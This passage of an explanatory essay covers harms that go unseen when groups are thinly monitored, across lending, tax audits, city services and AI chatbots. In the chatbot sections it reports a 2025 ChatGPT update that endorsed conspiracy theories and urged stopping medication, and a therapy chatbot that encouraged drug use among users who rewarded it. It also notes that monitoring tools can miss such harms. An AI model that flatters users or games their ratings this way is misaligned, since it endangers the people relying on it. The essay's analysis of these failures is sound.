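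The mortgage results are less realistic because the reports were simulated. The researchers used 2019 data on about 183,000 people whose applications three large US lenders had denied. They counted a denial as harmful if the applicant's debts were low compared with their income, and searched 115 combinations of race, sex and age for groups with unusually many such denials. If everyone who was denied reported it and β was 1.2, the betting test flagged its first group after an average of 519 reports. That group's true rate of harm averaged 1.65 times the overall rate. Raising β to 1.8 increased the wait to almost 10,000 reports.

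The researchers also simulated applicants who were more or less likely to report depending on their finances. The betting test still flagged groups with high rates of harm. But when the researchers used a faster, less careful test, set β to 1.6 and had people in the worst financial health report most, the first group flagged had on average only 1.05 times the overall rate of harm. None of the simulations made reporting depend directly on race, sex or age, so they didn't include a group that stays silent because it distrusts the lender or the complaint system.

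### Twice the harm and half the reports

To infer harm from an excess of reports, the administrator must assume a limit on how readily people report. Suppose no group files more than $b$ times the average number of reports per harm. Then any group the test correctly flags suffers harm at least $\beta/b$ times as often as average. With $\beta$ at 1.75 and $b$ at 1.25, that is 1.4 times. The assumption limits only over-reporting, so it protects against false accusations of harm but doesn't help detect harm in groups that report too little.

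For example, a lender might have 10,000 customers, 200 of them in a thinly observed group. Members of this group suffer harm twice as often as the other customers but are half as likely to report it.

| | Thinly observed group | Other customers |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 200 | 9,800 |
| Harmed | 40 (20%) | 980 (10%) |
| Reports | 10 (25% of those harmed) | 490 (50% of those harmed) |
| Reports per 100 customers | 5 | 5 |

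The group has 2% of the customers and files 2% of the reports, so the test finds no excess. Collecting more reports wouldn't help. If the group's members were a third as likely to report as other customers, the group would even look safer than average. To find the harm, the lender would need a separate estimate of reporting rates or a direct sample of the group's cases.

### What monitoring after release can miss

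In April 2025, informal reports from users exposed a serious problem in ChatGPT. OpenAI had changed the underlying model, and users soon posted examples of it endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking medication. OpenAI had reversed the change by 29 April. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, point out that this problem was unusually easy to notice because it seemed to affect all kinds of users and the examples made entertaining posts. A failure that harms a small group in an unremarkable way may never attract that attention.

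Dai and colleagues propose formal systems that collect individual reports, look for patterns and lead to a specific action, such as restoring an earlier model. They know of no public system like this in mainstream use for AI. A user's relatives could also report harm under their proposal. That might help when the user is satisfied with dangerous advice, but if she has nobody close to her, the harm would still go unreported.

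Companies can look for patterns without waiting for reports. Clio, a tool from Anthropic, groups similar chat transcripts into clusters and uses Anthropic's model Claude to label each one. This can reveal uses that nobody expected. However, a problem that affects a few Yoruba speakers could end up in a large cluster labelled as medical questions.

Protecting users' privacy can make small groups even harder to see. Suppose a company with 10 million users analyses conversations from a random 100,000 of them and, to avoid exposing individuals, hides any cluster with fewer than 100 people. A problem that harms 5,000 users would affect about 50 people in the sample, so analysts would never see it. Lowering the threshold would reveal the problem but make individuals easier to identify. Tripling the sample would bring the cluster to about 150 people, above the threshold, but the company would then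 analyse more people's conversations.

Published test results can also leave out what a group needs to know. The government institutes reported how many answers were acceptable in each language but identified the models only as A and B. A Kiswahili speaker can learn that one was much safer than the other, but not which one. Meta's engineers published a more useful figure: how often a chatbot replied in the wrong language.

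Safety claims from AI laboratories may be based on counts of something other than users. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined selected claims of zero or nearly zero failures. OpenAI's figure was based on repeated attempts at one task, and Anthropic's on challenge tasks with up to 30 attempts each. Neither figure can establish an upper bound on harm to a group of users. The paper covered only one claim per developer, so it can't show what the laboratories report elsewhere.

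### What "no harm found" should state

A reader can interpret a finding of no harm only if the evaluator says who was in the sample, how many cases it included and how high the harm rate could still be. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* notes that a reported 0% may not mean zero cases when the developer gives no denominator or rounding rule. One failure in 300 tests is 0.3%, which rounds to 0%.

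An evaluation should describe its sample specifically enough to show whom the result covers. Kaur adds that test inputs must resemble real use and that the system must also behave well on prompts outside the test. Finding no harm with questions translated from English is weak evidence that the system will handle safely what Yoruba speakers would ask in their own words.

An evaluator should report the number of people as well as the number of conversations. If 150 clean conversations come from 15 people, and the chatbot treats each person consistently, she has little more than 15 independent cases. By the rule of three, the harm rate could then still be nearly 20%. She also needs a higher upper limit on the harm rate if she tests many groups. With 150 clean, independent cases from each of 20 groups, she can be 95% confident that any one group's rate is below 2%, but to be as confident about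 all 20 at once, she has to raise the limit to 4%.

A developer could report that it sampled one medical conversation from each of 150 Yoruba-speaking adults in Nigeria, and that two Yoruba speakers read every conversation and found no harmful advice. It should add that up to 2% of such conversations could still be harmful, or 4% if the readers miss half of the harmful ones.

The same calculation applies to an empty complaint log. *Missing data as data* explains that a city can be more confident that burglary is rare if 99% of residents report no burglaries than if 10% do and the rest are silent. If a system has 1,000 users and 5% of harmed users would complain, an empty log is about as informative as 50 clean cases, and up to 6% of users could have been harmed. If nobody knows what share of harmed users would complain, an empty log puts no upper limit on how many were harmed.

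## Which repairs work, and what do they cost?

An evaluation can show that a system is failing a sparsely monitored group, but the group gets no more help until someone changes what the system learns from or rewards. Most of these changes take effort away from something else, and collecting more records can also put the people described in them at risk.

### Checking places the model ranks low

*Exploration* means using some actions to learn about places or people the current model ranks low. Suppose a housing department makes 100 inspections a month at the addresses its model ranks highest, and finds problems at 30 of them. If it moves 10 of those inspections to addresses drawn at random, where 10% have problems, it can expect to find problems at 28 addresses, 27 from the 90 targeted inspections and 1 from the 10 random ones.

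Over a year, the department gives up about 24 of 360 finds to make 120 random checks. The actual loss is probably smaller, since the department would drop its least promising inspections first.

The random checks give an unbiased estimate of how common problems are, because complaints don't affect which addresses the department draws. But the estimate could still easily be off by 5 percentage points. A district with a tenth of the city's addresses would get only about 12 checks. Even if 20% of its homes had problems, the department would have a 7% chance of finding none. The department could draw half the sample from that district and give those results less weight in the citywide average. It should also keep the addresses secret, for the same reason the EPA's inspector general wanted to restrict access to the air monitoring schedule.

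The US Internal Revenue Service runs two separate sets of audits. It targets one at people who probably owe more tax. For the other, it picks people at random within set categories of taxpayers to measure how much tax people underreport overall. It trains one of its targeting models on the random audits alone, so that the model doesn't learn only about the kinds of people it already flags.

Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested whether one set of audits could both maximize revenue and produce population estimates. Working with the IRS, they used its random audits of returns from 2006 to 2014 to represent all taxpayers. Each year, a simulated agency chose 600 returns from more than 10,000, learned the results a year later and retrained its model.

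Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, predicts how much tax each return underreports and sorts the returns into bins by predicted risk. It then draws a bin, with riskier bins more likely to come up, and audits a random return from that bin. Every return has a known chance $p_a$ of an audit, so the agency can estimate the average amount of underreported tax as

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{\sum_{\text{all}} w_a} \sum_{\text{audited}} \frac{w_a r_a}{p_a},$$

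where $r_a$ is the extra tax that the audit found and $w_a$ is a weight that makes the returns match the national population. A return with a 5% chance of an audit therefore stands for 20 like it. The correction to the policing urn relied on the same principle.

| How the agency chose returns | Tax found over nine years | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate (standard deviation) | Audits that found under $200 |
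|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions, with 10% random | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| All random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Choosing a tenth of the returns at random cut the bias by more than half and cost about 5% of the revenue. Even that cost is uncertain, because the revenue differences among the first three rows could be due to chance.

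Adaptive Bin Sampling nearly eliminated the bias, but its estimates varied far more. With bias and variation combined, its typical error would be about 31%, compared with 19% for an agency that audited the cases with the highest predictions and 10% for one that also audited some cases at random. Averaging estimates from several years would reduce the variation but not the bias. Henderson and colleagues argue that public agencies often need a guarantee against bias. An agency that needs a usable figure this year might still prefer to include random audits alongside those chosen by prediction.

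The experiment probably understates the danger of never exploring. Every simulated agency audited at random for its first two years, so even the one that then audited only the people with the highest predictions began with 1,200 random results. An agency that had audited only people it suspected would start with a worse model.

Random audits also burden people who did nothing wrong, and they are easy to cut because their benefits come later. *Tax Gap*, a 2024 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, shows that the random sample shrank from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to 14,200 for 2015. For 2021, the IRS used AI models to help choose 4,000 returns. It drew 1,500 from across the population, partly to look for new kinds of underreporting, and picked the other 2,500 because their filers were likely to owe a lot more tax. The IRS adopted this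 approach before fully evaluating it.

The new sample includes fewer than 500 people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers, down from more than 2,500. This reduction spares some honest claimants an audit, but it at least doubles the margin of error for the group.

Choosing whom to audit at random can't reveal problems that auditors fail to notice. The IRS estimated that individuals underreported $145 billion a year in tax for 2014–2016, and GAO notes that a statistical adjustment for problems the auditors missed raised the estimate to $278 billion. The adjustment accounts for nearly half of the higher figure.

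Random audits also don't help policymakers if the results don't reach them. Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* explains that the latest tax gap projections still draw on audits of 2014–2016 returns. The IRS had planned an update for autumn 2025, but Bell's *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount* reported in September 2026 that it was still delayed. IRS officials also told GAO that staff cuts will mean fewer audits, which may leave the IRS without enough data to retrain its models.

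### Guaranteeing a minimum level of service

Exploration corrects an organisation's estimates but does not change its target. If the road department learned from a survey that district B had as many potholes as district A, a target that counted closed reports would still favour A.

A service floor changes the target by guaranteeing each area a minimum amount of help, based on a measure of need that doesn't depend on complaints. In the pothole example, the city could require at least 40 repairs in each district. Crews would still fix 80 potholes, but the expected number of closed reports would fall from 72, when every crew went to A, to 48. This would look like a one-third drop in performance under the old target, so managers who adopt a floor also need to stop judging the department by closed reports.

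Many cities promise to respond to problems within a set number of days. The promise does little if the city makes it without checking what its staff can do. New York promises to respond to illegal tree damage within 8 days and to dangerous trees within 14, but Liu and Garg found that inspectors usually reached the dangerous trees sooner and missed many deadlines for both.

They simulated better ways to handle 75,076 inspection requests from 2019 by changing how many inspections each borough got and which problems inspectors visited first. Their score multiplies the typical delay by the seriousness of the problem and counts a request that nobody inspects as a 100-day delay. In the table, the city's actual 2019 performance is set at 100, and lower is better.

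| Policy | Total cost of delays | Gap between best-served and worst-served boroughs |
|---|---|---|
| Actual inspections | 100 | 100 |
| Most efficient | 80 | 83 |
| Balanced | 81 | 45 |
| Most equal | 90 | 43 |

The most equal policy was 12.8% less efficient than the most efficient one. The balanced policy was nearly as equal and lost only 1% in efficiency. When tested on data from 2021 and 2022, it still beat the city's actual performance on both measures. Greater equality required little loss of efficiency partly because long delays in one borough also add to the city's total. The trade-off shrank further when the researchers assumed 25% more inspection capacity.

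These policies measure delay from the first report, so they leave out the time people take to report a problem. The most equal policy would cut Queens's share of inspections from 39.6% to 35.4% and raise Manhattan's from 7.2% to 8.2%. But people in Queens take about twice as long as people in Manhattan to report a damaged tree, so Queens would wait longer overall even if inspectors arrived equally fast after a report in both boroughs. A floor based on reports alone could take inspectors away from Queens. Including the estimated reporting delays, which Liu and Garg say is possible, might send some back.

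Changing the target can also help people who get too much attention. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) estimated that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although the agency doesn't know anyone's race. Among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, much of the gap arises because the IRS prioritises catching overclaimed credits of this kind over other errors.

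Elzayn and colleagues calculate that if the IRS instead targeted total underreported tax, while auditing the same number of people who claim the credit, a smaller share of those audited would be Black and the audits would uncover more underreporting. The average audit would cost more, because more audits would examine business income and fewer would check whether a claimed child qualified. Similarly, in Henderson and colleagues' simulations, the methods that recovered more tax tended to choose people with higher incomes. Both results come from models of audit selection, not from a change in whom the IRS audits.

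### Rewarding a chatbot for its worst-served users

Developers can set a similar floor for a language model. Suppose 90% of users rate a brief answer 10 and a detailed one 7, while the other 10% rate them 2 and 6. The brief answer has the higher average, 9.2 compared with 6.9, so a reward model trained on everyone's ratings together would favour it. A developer could instead train a separate reward model for each group and choose the chatbot's behaviour $\pi$ to achieve

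$$\max_{\pi} \min_{g} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_g],$$

where $r_g$ is the reward for group $g$. The chatbot would then give the detailed answer, because its lowest group score is 6 instead of 2. The majority loses 3 points and the minority gains 4.

This method, MaxMin-RLHF, applies the idea behind distributionally robust optimization to groups that the developer can name. Like the service floor, it needs data about the group it protects. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that the minority got worse answers as its share of the training data shrank. This is probably because the minority's reward model has fewer comparisons to learn from, so the chatbot is trained on a poor estimate of what the minority wants. The paper proposes learning features that all groups share, which would let the minority's model also learn from the majority's data.

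A good reward model for minority users may not be enough to stop a chatbot from neglecting them. During reinforcement learning, developers usually penalise a chatbot for moving too far from an earlier version of itself, called the reference model. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the reference model tends to imitate majority behaviour, so the penalty pulls the chatbot back towards the majority. The researchers use separate reference models for majority and minority users.

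The evidence on these methods is still thin. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) found that averaging preferences served minority groups worse, and it recommends keeping their preferences separate when training the reward model. But it used controlled preference data and fixed groups, and left tests on production data to later work. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes some of the work on explicit rules for combining preferences as not yet settled practice.

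Worst-group rewards address neglect but not exploitation. In the therapy chatbot experiment, the model encouraged drug use in the 2% of simulated users who rewarded it for doing so. Those users gave high ratings, so they would not have counted as the worst-served group. A developer would need someone to judge the advice itself. If a group rarely rates anything, the developer also has to collect comparisons for that group first, as Meta did to correct its chatbots' replies in Hindi.

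### Adding sensors and encouraging reports

A city that puts new sensors where it already has the most records will learn little about anywhere else. It could instead put each new sensor where it would reduce uncertainty the most. If the readings in a district vary independently with variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $n$ sensors has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$, and one more sensor reduces it by

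$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} - \frac{\sigma^2}{n+1} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n(n+1)}.$$

A fifth sensor in a thinly observed district reduces the variance by $\sigma^2/20$, while a twenty-sixth in a well-covered district reduces it by only $\sigma^2/650$. Even if planners weighted these gains by population, the well-covered district would need more than 32 times as many residents to get the next sensor. Sparsely populated districts could still get too few sensors under that weighting, so a city might also guarantee every district a minimum number.

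Mobile sensors can cover more streets for less money. Data-Smart City Solutions' *Sensors and Smartphones* describes phones and cameras mounted on public works trucks and other city vehicles that already drive the streets every day. If their routes include every street, coverage doesn't depend on which residents own a phone or choose to use an app. Equipping a specialised survey vehicle can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while one phone-based system cost cities little more than the phone. At the time, Boston's staff inspected every street by eye once every three years.

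The article covers how these systems work and what they cost, but has no figures on whether they changed where crews went. The best measurements of how sensors affect service come from China's air monitors and Chicago's gunshot microphones. In Chicago, people who called the police about other problems waited longer, apparently because there were too few officers, so a city that adds sensors should also budget for staff to respond to the alerts.

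Encouraging residents to report problems is cheaper, but its effect depends on how the city uses the reports. Suppose a campaign doubles district B's pothole reports from 30 to 60, while district A's stay at 90 and the department still makes 80 repairs. If the department divides repairs in proportion to reports, B's repairs rise from 20 to 32 and A's fall from 60 to 48. If it sends every crew to the district with the most reports, B still gets none. Boston's sidewalk surveys are somewhat encouraging, but they didn't test a campaign like this one.

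### When people would rather stay unseen

A record that helps one agency send a repair crew can also help another find someone to arrest or deport. This is the most serious objection to closing gaps in coverage, because being on file may be most dangerous for the people who would benefit most from help.

*The Surveillance Gap* (Gilman and Green, 2018) describes how being unseen harms undocumented immigrants, day labourers, homeless people and people with felony convictions in the United States. Employers can more easily withhold wages from a labourer who has no pay slips. People whom the census misses lose political representation, and they lose funding because US agencies use census-related data to distribute it ($446.7 billion in 2008).

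Yet some people in these groups deliberately stay out of official records. When a governor of Virginia tried to restore voting rights to people with felony convictions, his office couldn't find thousands of them. Many of the people volunteers reached were delighted, but others wanted nothing to do with the state, including its elections. Gilman and Green warn that counting people can draw them into harmful systems without improving those systems.

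People whose needs are poorly monitored can also have little privacy, as Secure Communities showed. According to a review of the article in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, scholars of poverty law see poor communities as already under intense surveillance. Whatever its purpose, a new sensor or database there would add to that surveillance.

Gilman and Green want people to have more control over what they reveal. In Seattle, a coalition of shelters and tent camps opposed a compulsory database of homeless people and threatened to move all their residents into public parks. The city agreed to make the database voluntary, so people could get services without giving information and shelters could get funding without taking part. The change put federal money at risk. A voluntary database also leaves out the people who decline, so a low count doesn't show low need.

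A worker centre developed an app for day labourers in New York to record their hours, pay and employers. It lets them collect evidence of wage theft and decide when to share it, although critics warn that the government could obtain the data. In Ann Arbor, Michigan, homeless people photographed their daily lives for an exhibition and a public forum. The project raised the participants' self-esteem, and officials learned that some shelter residents held several jobs. But it didn't substantially change the city's plan to build a new shelter on the edge of town, although the participants wanted it elsewhere.

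An anonymous survey can measure need without creating a file on anyone. If people distrust even that, the interviewer can ask each person to toss a coin in private, say "yes" if it lands heads, and answer truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is true. But if 60% of people say "yes", about 50 percentage points come from heads, and the other 10 come from the half who answered truthfully, so the true rate is about 20%. The coin toss makes the estimate less precise, so the survey needs about six times as many people to be as accurate as one with direct answers. The earlier sample of 100 homes, which came within 8 points of the truth, would need to include 600 to be as accurate.

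A service floor can use such a survey because it needs only a total for each district. Sending a repair crew requires an address, so limits on data use matter there. Some US states and counties limit police cooperation with immigration authorities, partly so that immigrants will report crimes. The fall in reporting after Secure Communities began makes that reasoning plausible. But it doesn't show how fully reporting would recover once the cooperation stopped, since people may remember the risk long after the policy changes.

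A promise not to share addresses also lasts only as long as the policy behind it. A housing office could offer stronger protection by deleting each tenant's name and address after the repair, since nobody can demand a record that no longer exists. But the office would then lose the history it needs to spot a boiler that fails every winter. Keeping the boiler's repair record without the tenant's name would partly solve that problem, but in a two-apartment house the address alone may identify her.
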